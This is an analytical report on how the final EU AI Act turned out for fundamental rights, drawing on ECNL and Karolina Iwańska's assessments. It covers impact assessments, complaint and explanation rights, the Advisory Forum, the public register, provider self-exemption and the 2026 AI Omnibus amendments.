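# What the final EU AI Act won and lost for fundamental rights, according to Karolina Iwańska and ECNL

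## Iwańska, ECNL and the December 2023 agreement

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on AI. The EU adopted it in 2024 after three years of negotiation, in which civil society groups pressed for stronger protection of fundamental rights while governments and companies wanted freedom to develop and use the technology. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), an organisation in The Hague that works on laws affecting civil society and civic freedoms, campaigned on the Act from the beginning. The human rights lawyer Karolina Iwańska led the campaign. ECNL won some of the safeguards it wanted but lost several fights over exemptions, and it published its own assessments of these gains and losses from December 2023 onwards.

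Iwańska came to ECNL from the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group in Warsaw, where she was a lawyer and policy analyst. According to the Mozilla Foundation's profile *Karolina Iwańska*, she was also a Mozilla EU Tech Policy Fellow in 2019/20 and studied online advertising that does not depend on tracking people. According to the data protection conference CPDP, she led ECNL's digital rights work in the EU, chiefly on the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. On 9 December 2024, Forus's *Digital Futures* (2024) introduced her as ECNL's Digital Civic Space Advisor and the guest of its first episode.

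The assessment comes from three documents. ECNL published the first in December 2023 without a byline. Iwańska co-wrote the second, from April 2024, with three others, and is the first named of five authors on the third, from August 2024. Their judgements therefore belong to ECNL or to all the authors jointly.

### How the Act works

The legislators sorted AI systems by risk. The Act bans the practices in the top category outright. The European Commission's page *AI Act* lists nine of them, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Most of the Act's duties apply only to the next category, high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a surgical robot, or because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The annex includes sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding on credit or public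 benefits, policing and migration control. Limited-risk systems have only transparency duties, and minimal-risk systems have none. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have separate rules.

The duties also depend on whether an organisation is a provider or a deployer. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society* (Iwańska, Skoric and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tool that scores welfare recipients for risk. If a company sells the tool to several municipalities, the company is the provider and each municipality is a deployer. If Amsterdam builds a tool in-house, or commissions one and runs it under the city's name, the city has to meet both sets of duties.

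The AI Act follows the pattern of EU product-safety law. A manufacturer checks its product against the requirements and puts it on sale, and a national market surveillance authority can step in if there is a problem. Providers likewise assess most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III themselves, and only biometric systems can require an outside assessor. The duties in such a scheme run between companies and authorities. A welfare recipient whom an AI system flags as a fraud risk neither buys the product nor uses it, and the Commission's original proposal gave that person no right to complain or to receive an explanation. Much of what ECNL campaigned for would have given people in that position some standing in the law.

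The main dates are these:

- April 2021: the Commission proposes the Act.
- 8 December 2023: negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reach a political agreement.
- 13 March 2024: Parliament approves the text.
- May to August 2024: the Council adopts the Act, which enters into force on 1 August.
- July 2026: Parliament and the Council amend the Act through a regulation known as the AI Omnibus.

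The last of these changed when the high-risk duties start. Most were due to start on 2 August 2026. In the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They said technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

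### What ECNL and its allies asked for

By the autumn of 2023 the Act was in trilogue, the closed negotiation in which Parliament, the Council and the Commission agree on a law's text. On 28 September the European Civic Forum announced in *The AI Act must protect the Rule of Law* (2023) an open letter to the legislators. The forum had drafted it with ECNL and the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), and more than 60 organisations signed.

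Their first demand concerned the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), in which an organisation examines how a high-risk system would affect people's rights before using it. Parliament's version of the Act already required these assessments. In the letter, which Amnesty International signed and published, the organisations asked for FRIAs on all high-risk systems and insisted that public authorities, including the police, carry them out. Liberties, in its press release *Civil Society Calls on EU Legislators to Ensure the AI Act Protects...*, referred to "all deployers", which includes private companies. The signatories wanted the findings to be public, accessible to the people affected, and open to feedback and review.

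The letter contains no explicit demand that affected people take part in the assessment itself. *Packed with loopholes* (Day, Iwańska and colleagues, 2024) later made that demand most clearly, arguing that civil society and affected people, especially from marginalised groups, should contribute their knowledge while an authority or company is still working out what harm its system could do. The coalition wanted a right to influence the assessment as well as a right to read it once it was finished.

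The signatories also asked legislators to delete two provisions. The first, proposed by the Council, would have fully exempted AI systems developed or used for national security from the Act. The signatories accepted that national security can sometimes justify limits on rights, but wanted legislators to require a case-by-case assessment under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. They cited Pegasus, spyware that buyers in some EU countries had used against journalists, civil society and opposition politicians. The second provision, added in newer drafts, let providers decide that their own systems were not high-risk. The signatories wanted to return to the Commission's original rule on high-risk uses.

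Parliament supported the coalition on FRIAs, and the national security exclusion was the Council's idea. But the signatories noted that both the Council's and Parliament's drafts contained the providers' right to exempt themselves. Negotiators reconciling two drafts have little reason to remove something found in both, so removing this right was probably the hardest demand to win.

In October ECNL joined Amnesty International (2023) and other groups in a second letter, this time to Parliament's negotiators. The groups urged the negotiators to defend Parliament's position and not to give up fundamental rights impact assessments and other protections to reach a deal. By then the groups evidently feared concessions from their allies as well as pressure from their opponents.

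### The statement of 13 December 2023

Five days after the agreement, ECNL published its response, *EU reaches agreement on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023). There was no final text yet, and ECNL was relying on press releases and media reports. Officials still had to work out crucial details in technical meetings during December and January.

ECNL counted the FRIA as the main gain, won after two years of advocacy with its partners in European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups. According to the media reports, the duty would apply to all public deployers and some private ones, which was already less than the coalition had asked for. ECNL also listed several new limits on AI, among them a partial ban on live facial recognition in public spaces and a ban on emotion recognition at work and in education. It doubted how much these limits would achieve in practice,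 since many had exceptions or applied only in certain settings. Emotion recognition, for instance, stayed legal in policing and migration, where ECNL expected it to do the most harm.

The December statement does not mention the new rights for affected people to complain about high-risk systems and to receive an explanation of decisions based on them. Other organisations welcomed these rights in *European Civil Society on the AI Act deal*, the European AI & Society Fund's round-up of reactions. They were a gain for the campaign because they partly filled the gap in the product-safety model.

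ECNL was mainly worried about the exemptions. It expected a blanket exclusion for national security, which governments could use to escape the other safeguards, and it thought the police would probably not have to register their systems publicly or publish the results of their FRIAs. It also warned that developers could avoid all the Act's obligations by declaring their systems not high-risk. That last warning was too strong, at least for the current law, because a provider that does this must still document its reasoning and register the system.

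Much of the statement consists of open questions. ECNL did not know whether the final text would set criteria for fundamental rights impact assessments or oblige the Commission to write guidelines with civil society, how much of each assessment the public would see, or whether anyone could challenge a bad one. It did not know which crimes would count as serious enough for the police to use facial recognition on recorded footage. It also did not know whether the ban on sorting people by sensitive traits inferred from biometric data would apply to law enforcement at all. These questions identified what the text needed to include, but they are not evidence that the legislators had left it out.

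ECNL was more definite about how the deal was made. The closed-door talks lasted over 36 hours, including a first session of 22 hours without a break. ECNL said that after a night without sleep, the Council Presidency pressed Parliament's negotiators to accept far-reaching concessions on national security and law enforcement that nobody had discussed in the preparatory meetings. ECNL concluded that trilogues shut out citizens and favour well-connected lobbyists, and called on the EU institutions to reform them.

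The length of the talks is not in dispute. The European AI & Society Fund also describes a 36-hour marathon, and its press list includes a headline from Germany's *Handelsblatt* about exhausted negotiators adjourning after 22 hours. The charge about the concessions is harder to check, since the meetings were closed and ECNL names no source for it. The national security exclusion cannot have been a surprise in December, because ECNL and its allies had asked legislators in September to reject it. Day and colleagues later wrote that the exemption entered the Act in the last stages of the trilogue, which makes sense if they meant that Parliament accepted it then. The complaint holds up best in a narrower form, that Parliament gave way on particular terms with little chance to examine them.

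Industry was unhappy too. DOT Europe (2023), a Brussels association of internet companies, called the deal a significant departure from the Act's original risk-based approach, under which the weight of regulation follows the danger of a particular use. Its director general, Siada El Ramly, said that the agreement ignored the specific features of the technology and showed no clear understanding of "where one technology ends and the other begins". The association named no provision, so its objection is difficult to test against the text. (Its release bears the date 7 December, a day before the agreement, although it treats the deal as already announced.)

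DOT Europe was worried about rules for technology companies, while ECNL's strongest objections concerned police forces, border authorities and intelligence services. Complaints from both sides therefore do not show that the negotiators struck a fair balance, since Parliament could have conceded too much to governments and still have asked more of companies than they wanted. Both sides were concerned about haste. DOT Europe warned against neglecting technical discussions for the sake of speed, and Day and colleagues later blamed haste for gaps and legal uncertainty in the final Act.

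### Two verdicts on the adopted text

Jonathan Day and Eva Simon of Liberties, Iwańska of ECNL and Kerttu Willamo of the European Civic Forum wrote *Packed with loopholes*, which appeared on 3 April 2024, three weeks after Parliament's vote. They argued that the Act fails to protect the rule of law and civic space, meaning the conditions in which people can associate, assemble, protest and speak freely, and that it puts the interests of industry, security services and law enforcement first. They named five flaws: bans full of gaps, self-assessment by providers, weak standards for fundamental rights impact assessments, the national security exemption, and no guaranteed role for civil society in implementing the law.

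They credited the Act with demanding high standards of documentation and data quality from developers. But they criticised the measures meant to protect rights directly, and how much the legislators had left for the Commission to settle later through guidelines and secondary rules.

This verdict is least well supported on industry. Day and colleagues say that commercial lobbyists and representatives of the police and security services greatly influenced the Act, but they give no figures for meetings or spending, and DOT Europe's reaction does not suggest that it thought it had won. Their case about the police and security services rests on exemptions that readers can check in the Act.

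Four months later, five ECNL authors (Iwańska, Vanja Skoric, Francesca Fanucci, Berna Keskindemir and Sushruta Kokkula) took a more positive tone in *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society*. They still found the Act full of far-reaching exceptions, especially in law enforcement and migration. But they also called it "a real opportunity" to make AI more transparent and accountable, above all in the public sector, provided that the authorities implement it properly. The April paper had raised the fear that the list of bans would become "empty declarations". Iwańska and her colleagues now called the list "a major win for civil society advocacy", though they thought its exceptions could still undermine it.

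The purpose of the August report explains much of the difference. The European AI & Society Fund commissioned it as a guide for campaigners and the foundations that fund them, and such a guide has to rest on the assumption that further work is worth funding. ECNL had not withdrawn its objections. The April paper had already expressed hope that a template from the Commission's new AI Office would repair some of the FRIA's weaknesses, so the two texts differ less in their analysis than in their expectations for the years after adoption.

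The Act has taken effect more slowly than either group expected. Iwańska and colleagues were writing about a law due to apply almost in full by 2026. The AI Omnibus has since postponed several duties, including the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), and as of December 2026 the Act has not yet required any deployer to carry one out.

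## Impact assessments, complaints and participation

The fundamental rights impact assessment that ECNL welcomed in December 2023 became Article 27 of the Act. Other provisions let people complain to an authority or ask for an explanation of a decision, and give civil society seats on an advisory body. These provisions are the Act's main concessions to people who neither sell nor use AI systems, and ECNL got less than it wanted on each of them.

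### What Article 27 requires

The European Commission's *Article 27*, an online copy of the article as adopted in 2024, sets out which deployers must carry out a FRIA. Public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must assess every high-risk use listed in Annex III except critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply. Other private companies must do so only if they use AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance, so most of those covered are banks and insurers. A private employer that sorts job applications with AI does not have to carry out a FRIA, although the Act treats that use as high-risk.

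The deployer must complete the assessment before it first uses the system. A city that buys a tool for scoring welfare recipients, for instance, would have to set out:

- the process in which it will use the tool, in line with the provider's intended purpose;
- how long and how often it intends to use it;
- which categories of people the tool is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to those people, taking into account what the provider has disclosed;
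- how staff will oversee the tool, following the provider's instructions;
- what the city will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and its arrangements for complaints.

The city then sends the results to the market surveillance authority on a standard form. It can skip this step if the authority has cleared the system under an emergency procedure, for example for exceptional reasons of public security. Article 27 does not require the city to wait for the authority's approval. The city must update the assessment when it considers any of the information out of date. In similar cases, it may rely on an earlier FRIA or on the provider's existing impact assessment. Public bodies must also enter a summary of the findings in the EU database.

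### How the April 2024 criticisms hold up

Day and colleagues objected that deployers must list possible effects on fundamental rights but have no clear duty to decide whether those effects are acceptable, or to prevent them where possible. The wording of Article 27 supports this objection. The city could record that its tool is likely to flag migrants more often than other residents, describe a complaints desk for people wrongly flagged, and have completed every item on the list. The article does not require the city to consider whether it needs the tool, whether the benefit justifies the harm, or at what point it should give up the plan.

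They slightly overstate the problem when they say that deployers only have to specify what they will do once risks materialise. The city must also describe its human oversight, which can prevent harm if a caseworker checks a score before anyone stops a payment. But the city only has to describe how it will follow the provider's instructions on oversight, not consider whether that oversight is enough for its own caseload.

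Parliament had wanted deployers to consult outsiders, including civil society and the people affected. According to Iwańska and colleagues, the final text mentions this only in a recital, an explanatory passage that precedes the articles of an EU law. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but create no duties of their own, so a deployer may write the whole assessment without speaking to anyone outside the organisation. This is probably the most damaging omission, because people on benefits may know about errors in the city's records that the provider and the welfare office have missed.

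The last criticism is that public authorities do not have to consider the rule of law. Article 27 covers harm to people and groups, so a court that uses AI to research the law would have to consider the parties to its cases, but not the effect on the judiciary as an institution. A fair hearing before an independent court is itself a fundamental right, which narrows the gap. The gap matters more for gradual effects, such as judges coming to defer to software, where it is hard to identify a group that is harmed.

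The best reply to these criticisms is that other rules supplement Article 27. Day and colleagues note that providers must assess and monitor risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 9 of the Act also requires providers to reduce those risks until they can judge the remainder acceptable, a judgement that Article 27 does not require. Deployers must suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. Public authorities must also respect the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights when they apply EU law, so completing an impact assessment does not make a discriminatory welfare tool lawful.

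Data protection law also fills part of the gap. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before processing personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The organisation must assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate and, where appropriate, seek the views of the people concerned. Many systems that need a FRIA will also need a DPIA.

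The reply is stronger in theory than in practice. A company that sells one scoring tool to twenty cities cannot know how each city's staff will use the scores or which residents the city's records describe badly. Legislators required a separate assessment from deployers because risks also arise from the way an organisation uses a system. If a deployer relies on the provider's assessment, as Article 27 allows in similar cases, the assessment may miss these local details. The critics are right that Article 27 does not require the deployer to decide in writing, with reasons, whether the effects on people are acceptable, but their criticism does not apply to all of the surrounding law.

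### The template, ECNL's guide and the AI Omnibus

Much now depends on the template questionnaire for deployers that Article 27 requires the Commission's AI Office to develop. Iwańska and colleagues proposed that civil society write its own prototype during 2024 and present it to the AI Office early in 2025. They wanted to build on existing methods such as the Dutch Fundamental Rights and Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and ECNL was discussing a joint project with Utrecht University. They also planned to seek government support, naming the Netherlands first and possibly Austria and Poland.

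A good template could include questions about consultation or alternatives to the system. But it could hardly make a deployer abandon a harmful plan, because the AI Office's task under the article is to help deployers comply "in a simplified manner". The article also sets no deadline for the template. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council repeated the instruction to develop a template, keeping the aim of simplified compliance and still setting no deadline. They added that the template must let deployers refer to their DPIAs.

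That addition is part of the only direct change that the AI Omnibus made to FRIAs. The 2024 text said that a FRIA should "complement" a DPIA where the two overlap. A deployer may now refer to the relevant sections of its DPIA or copy them into the FRIA. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026), a statement published four days after the political deal of 7 May, welcomed the outcome. Some industry groups had proposed abolishing FRIAs, and there was a risk during the negotiations that DPIAs would in effect replace them. ECNL objected to replacement because organisations do not publish DPIAs and because, in practice, DPIAs do not cover fundamental rights comprehensively, but it had recommended cross-references in its own guide to FRIAs.

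This position seems reasonable. Writing the same description twice protects nobody, and a deployer that reuses a serious analysis of proportionality from its DPIA will produce a better FRIA than Article 27 requires. The risk is that deployers will paste in a document about data security and do nothing more. ECNL was more worried about another part of the Omnibus, which weakened the duty to make sure that staff understand AI, because it expected less knowledgeable staff to carry out worse assessments.

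The Omnibus also affects which systems will ever need a FRIA. The duty starts on 2 December 2027, and the Act generally exempts high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before then, unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Private companies have no such final date, so a bank could keep using an older credit-scoring system indefinitely without a FRIA. Parliament and the Council explain that the exemption also covers new copies of an old model if its design stays the same. ECNL warned that providers would rush non-compliant systems to market before the deadline.

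### Complaints and explanations

A FRIA is supposed to catch problems before a system affects anyone. For people a system has already harmed, civil society won two new rights and an extension of an existing collective action procedure.

Under Article 85, "any natural or legal person" with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act has the right to complain to the market surveillance authority (*Article 85*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The complainant does not have to be a victim. The authority must take complaints into account in its surveillance work and set up a dedicated procedure for handling them.

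Day and colleagues claimed that authorities are "not obliged to respond". For complaints, this is correct under the Act itself, since Article 85 contains no duty to reply, investigate or give reasons. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a data protection authority must tell complainants about the progress and outcome of their case, and they can go to court if they hear nothing for three months. Iwańska and colleagues wrote, more precisely, that the authority does not have to issue a specific decision. They described Article 85 as a right to flag infringements and urged national authorities to include a duty to give feedback in their complaint procedures. The Act allows this, and a country's general administrative law may require a reply anyway.

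The AI Omnibus gave ECNL another argument here. It widened the AI Office's powers over certain systems, including those a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and confirmed that the Office may act on complaints under Article 85. If a national authority asks the Office to look into such a system, the Office must say within four months whether it will act, and explain any refusal. Legislators evidently thought a deadline and a reasoned answer were practical, but they did not extend them to members of the public.

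The claim does not fit the other new right, the right to an explanation, although Day and colleagues mention both in the same sentence. Under Article 86, people request the explanation from the deployer, not the authority. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, again with the exception of critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

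A resident who loses a benefit after a high risk score could therefore ask how much the score counted. Someone merely flagged for a closer check may have a weaker case, because it is doubtful whether a flag counts as a decision with significant effects. EU or national law can also restrict the right, and Iwańska and colleagues expected governments to do so mainly in policing and migration.

Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and the GDPR gives people some right to an explanation of automated decisions. Iwańska and colleagues thought Article 86 appeared to extend this to decisions that a human makes with AI's help. That would be a substantial gain, since public bodies commonly keep an official in the process. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, is more doubtful. It welcomes the right but argues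 that it may have limited practical effect because of the GDPR and because it covers only high-risk systems. The consumer organisation BEUC, which claims some of the credit for Article 86, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. Much will depend on whether courts read the Act's phrase "clear and meaningful" that way.

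Both rights formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus did not postpone them along with the rules on high-risk systems. People can already complain about a banned practice, for example, but they cannot yet complain that a city has failed to carry out a FRIA. The right to an explanation in Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Until then, a deployer has a good argument that it owes nobody an explanation under the Act.

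Legislators answered complaints about weak redress in the European Commission's *Recital 170*, which states that EU and national law already provide effective remedies for people harmed by AI. ECNL partly relies on the same idea, since Iwańska and colleagues advise campaigners to keep using the GDPR. But Day and colleagues deny that the older laws have effectively prevented violations. Those laws mostly don't list banned systems, so someone has to go to court and argue each case from general principles.

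### Who can act for whom

Few people have the time or money for such a case, so it matters whether an organisation can bring one for them. The EU's directive on collective redress allows approved bodies, such as consumer associations, to sue on behalf of a group of consumers, and they can now enforce the AI Act in this way. The directive covers only consumers, so in an example from Day and colleagues, an organisation could act for people harmed by a credit-scoring system but not for protesters whose freedoms the police have violated with biometric surveillance in the street.

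Iwańska and colleagues expected collective actions to be useful mainly against credit scoring, insurance pricing and general-purpose AI in the private sector. This leaves out much of what ECNL exists to protect, because the legislators chose to regulate AI through product law. EU product law has an established procedure for groups of customers, but nobody created an equivalent for people exercising their civic freedoms.

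The contrast is overstated in one respect, however, because an association is a legal person and can complain under Article 85 in its own name about the same cameras. Day and colleagues wrote of filing "a complaint" on behalf of protesters, but the association does not need a mandate from any of them, and no protester has to identify themselves to the authorities. Data protection law also allows people to ask a non-profit organisation to complain for them. But under the AI Act, the association cannot bring a collective claim to win the protesters compensation or a court order.

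An organisation that suspects discrimination but cannot see the documents could also take its suspicion to a public body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality body. Article 77 gives these bodies access to documentation that the Act requires, where they need it for their work. Since the Omnibus, they have to request it through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain it from the provider or deployer without undue delay if necessary. They can still ask companies directly where other laws give them that power.

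### The Advisory Forum

Deployers do not have to consult anyone, so civil society's best chance of influence is over how the EU interprets and enforces the Act. The Advisory Forum, which advises the Commission and the board of national representatives, is the only body under the Act whose members must include civil society. Day and colleagues described it as the only formal way for civil society to take part, which slightly overstates its role, since the Commission must also consult stakeholders on particular tasks, such as designing the EU database.

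The law sets loose rules for the forum's membership. Under *Article 67*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the forum must include industry, start-ups, small companies, civil society and academia, and must balance commercial and non-commercial interests. In 2024 Iwańska and colleagues wanted the Commission to go further by reserving as many seats for civil society as for other groups and explicitly requiring expertise in fundamental rights. They also wanted a definition of civil society that excluded organisations funded mainly by technology companies, as well as "longtermist" groups, which focus on existential risks from AI and in their view distract from present harms. The exclusion of longtermist groups is open to challenge, because a forum meant to represent a range of interests has no obvious reason to exclude non-profit groups for worrying about different dangers.

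For a long time the forum did not exist. Iwańska and colleagues had expected the Commission to take applications in late 2024, but the call did not close until September 2025. Seven months later ECNL coordinated a protest letter to the head of the AI Office, which Statewatch reproduces in *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*. The signatories, thirty organisations and five researchers, complained that they could not get clear information about the timetable. They argued that without the forum, the AI Office held discussions mainly with national governments' representatives, and groups needed money and Brussels contacts to be heard. In a May 2026 statement, ECNL repeated that the forum did not exist and said that the Commission had therefore prepared the AI Omnibus without it.

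The Commission appointed the forum on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026). Parliament and the Council had already reached a deal on the Omnibus by then, so the forum played no part in negotiating the first major revision of the law it advises on. The Commission chose 174 members from more than 700 applicants, for two-year terms that it can renew once. The members elect their own co-chairs, work partly in thematic subgroups, and give opinions when the Commission or the board asks for them.

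Article 67 does not guarantee the equal places that ECNL asked for. Academics can count as non-commercial members, so the Commission could satisfy the rule on balance while giving campaign groups far fewer seats than companies. The article also does not require members to have expertise in fundamental rights, but the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency has a permanent seat, alongside the EU's cybersecurity agency and three bodies that write technical standards.

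## The public register and the provider's right to exempt itself

Groups without a seat on the Advisory Forum can still complain about a harmful AI system, but they first have to know it is in use. The Act's main source of this information is the EU database, the Commission's register of high-risk systems. Providers and public authorities must make their own entries. Most of the database will be public, but not the entries on policing and migration. It will also list systems whose providers have exempted themselves, using the right that ECNL and its allies asked legislators in 2023 to delete.

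### What the database must contain

The European Commission's *Article 49* sets out who must register, and the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, which includes the changes of July 2026, lists the information they must enter:

- The provider of a high-risk system enters its contact details, the system's name, purpose and status, a short description of the data it uses and how it works, and the countries where it is available. It also uploads the instructions for use and a declaration that the system complies with the Act.
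- A public authority that uses the system enters its own contact details, a link to the provider's entry, a summary of its FRIA and, where it had to carry out a DPIA, a summary of that too.
- A provider that has exempted its system enters its contact details, the system's name, purpose and status, and the legal condition it relies on.

Under the European Commission's *Article 71*, the public part of the register should be machine-readable, so researchers could download the entries and compare them. The instructions for use may be the most valuable documents there. Iwańska and colleagues expected them to cover a system's performance, design and known risks. But the instructions describe only the product, so to learn what a particular city does with it, the public depends on the summary of the city's fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA).

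Many systems and users will be missing from the database. It covers only the uses listed in Annex III, so it leaves out AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Providers of AI for critical infrastructure register it at national level instead. A provider that thinks its system falls outside Annex III does not register it. Private companies that only use a high-risk system do not have to register unless they act on behalf of a public authority, although they may do so voluntarily.

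That last rule contradicts the April 2024 paper, in which Day and colleagues wrote that deployers of high-risk systems would in principle have to publish a summary of their FRIA, with exceptions for police and migration authorities. A bank, for example, must carry out a FRIA for credit scoring, but Article 27 does not require private deployers to publish anything, and the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, written for a prototype of the database, confirms that they have no duty to register. The August 2024 report makes the same mistake in its chapter on FRIAs, but its chapter on transparency correctly limits deployers' entries to the public sector.

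### A welfare tool and a polygraph

Suppose that in 2028 a company sells a city a new tool that scores welfare recipients for risk. Another company sells a country's border guard an AI polygraph, supposed to detect lies from signs such as facial expressions. Both uses are on the high-risk list, and both buyers, as public authorities, must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA).

| | City's welfare tool | Border guard's polygraph |
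|---|---|---|
| **Anyone can see** | Both companies' and authorities' equivalent of a full entry: who sells the tool and who uses it, its purpose, data and logic, the countries where it is available, the instructions for use, and summaries of the FRIA and any DPIA | Nothing |
| **Only authorities can see** | The FRIA results that the city sends to the market surveillance authority, and technical documents the authority asks for | In the database: who sells the polygraph and who uses it, its name, purpose and status, and the countries where it is available. Outside the database: the FRIA results and technical documents |
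| **The database does not record** | How many residents the city has scored, how often the scores were wrong, and what happened to the people flagged | The same facts about its use, and also its data and logic, the instructions for use, the declaration of compliance, and summaries of the FRIA and any DPIA |

Iwańska and colleagues wrote that the exceptions create "total opacity" about how the police and migration authorities use AI, and do not improve on the existing situation. This is correct for anyone relying on the public database, where a journalist could learn that a city scores welfare recipients but not that the border guard has bought a polygraph.

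The claim is too strong as a description of the whole law. The Commission and the national authority that supervises such systems will have a list of them, and the authority can use it to decide what to investigate. According to the recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, each national authority sees only its own country's part of the non-public section, so the list is little help to an authority that wants to know how a neighbouring country uses the same polygraph.

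The August 2024 report also gets some details of the non-public section wrong. It says police and migration authorities must register the findings of their FRIAs but not a link to the provider's entry, whereas Article 49 requires the link and not the findings. It says nobody has to register real-world tests of these systems, but the article lists the information about such tests that belongs in the non-public section. The report is right that leaving out the instructions and the description of the system's logic will make supervision harder, because an authority has to ask for that material and may not know that a system deserves a closer look until it has read it.

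People can also learn about a high-risk system when it is used on them, because deployers must tell them when they use it to make, or help make, decisions about them. The city would have to tell welfare recipients about the scores. A traveller would probably have a right to know about the polygraph if the border guard used it for an ordinary immigration check. If the check counted as law enforcement, the government could restrict that right, and Iwańska and colleagues expected most people affected by police systems to learn nothing. They advised campaigners to keep using freedom of information requests and procurement records, which the secrecy of the database does not rule out.

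### How a provider exempts itself

A use on the Annex III list normally makes a system high-risk. But under the European Commission's *Article 6*, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. The provider can rely on this exception if the system is intended to do one of four things:

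- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into fixed categories;
- improve something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter;
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it (software might check whether a teacher has marked some exams unusually harshly);
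- prepare for an assessment, for example by translating the documents in a case file.

Meeting one condition is enough for an exemption, but a system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their behaviour or judge how reliable they are. The city's welfare tool could not be exempt, because scoring recipients for risk is profiling. Using the polygraph would almost certainly count as profiling too.

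A provider that thinks its system qualifies for the exemption must write down its assessment before selling the system or putting it into use. It must also register the system, and it must give the assessment to any national authority that asks for it. Under Article 80, a market surveillance authority that has sufficient reason to doubt the provider's conclusion must evaluate the system. If the authority finds the system to be high-risk, it orders the provider to comply with the rules. It can fine a provider that does not comply or that misclassified its system to avoid the requirements.

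In their April paper, Day and colleagues mention none of these safeguards. They describe a power to decide "unilaterally" that a listed system poses no significant risk, and say that the exception practically lets companies and public authorities get around the high-risk list. They don't mention that the list's most worrying systems, those that score or rank individuals, cannot use the exception. They do say that authorities would have to investigate exempted systems, but not that authorities can overrule the provider.

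### What remains of the objection

The basic complaint is still sound, because the provider is the first to decide whether its system is exempt and gains from deciding that it is. Day and colleagues were particularly worried about providers who call a system's work preparatory although it could influence decisions. For example, a tool that summarises asylum interviews for a caseworker need not profile anyone, and its provider could say that it only prepares the file. But if the summary leaves out a threat the applicant described, and the caseworker does not read the full transcript, the omission may determine the outcome of the case.

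They also objected that the exemption removes deployers' duties as well as the provider's. An asylum office that bought the exempted summarising tool would not have to carry out a FRIA or register its use, and an applicant would have no right under Article 86 to an explanation of the tool's role. Neither the office nor the applicant would have had a say in the provider's decision to exempt the tool. Iwańska and colleagues went further, writing that neither provider nor deployer would have obligations under the Act. Like ECNL's warning of December 2023, this is too broad, because the Act's bans also apply to exempted systems.

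Even an honest provider may get the assessment wrong. According to *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, many of those who develop, sell or use high-risk AI do not know how to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically. The agency, which interviewed people from these groups as well as experts, warned that the Act's classification rules could lead to loopholes without further guidance.

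The Commission was supposed to publish that guidance, with examples of systems that are and are not high-risk, by 2 February 2026. It missed the deadline and in May published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) for comment. According to the law firm Freshfields, the draft lets part of a complex system escape the high-risk rules only if that part is genuinely separable, does strictly procedural or preparatory work, and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose. ECNL wanted the guidelines to include this kind of limit. If the Commission keeps it, the provider of the asylum tool would find it harder to claim an exemption.

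Day and colleagues' last concern was that the new authorities might lack the money or staff to check exempted systems. This concern has proved partly justified. In the AI Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council cited delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Without staff to read providers' assessments, an authority can make little use of its power to overrule them.

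The profiling rule could also become weaker without any change to the AI Act, because the Act borrows its concept of profiling from data protection law. The Commission has proposed a separate law, the Data Omnibus, that would narrow the GDPR's definition of personal data. In its May 2026 analysis of the AI Omnibus, ECNL warned that developers could then claim that their systems contain no personal data and so do no profiling. The Data Omnibus was still under negotiation at the time.

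### How the Omnibus changed the exempted entries

In its AI Omnibus proposal of November 2025, the Commission sought to abolish the registration of exempted systems. Providers would still have had to document their assessments, but authorities would have had no list of which providers to ask for them. Parliament and the Council rejected the change. ECNL described self-exemption as possibly the Act's biggest loophole. Although the April 2024 paper had not mentioned the registration duty, ECNL called keeping it the most important success of civil society's campaign on the Omnibus.

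ECNL also said that the final deal removed "two critical pieces of information" from the entries: the member states where a system is available or in use, and the justification for the exemption. The adopted text does delete points 7 and 9 of the list for exempted systems, which covered the provider's summary of its reasons and the countries. But it keeps point 6, so the public part of the database must still show which condition the provider relies on. People will be able to see that a company considers its tool for translating job applications "preparatory", without the company's reasons.

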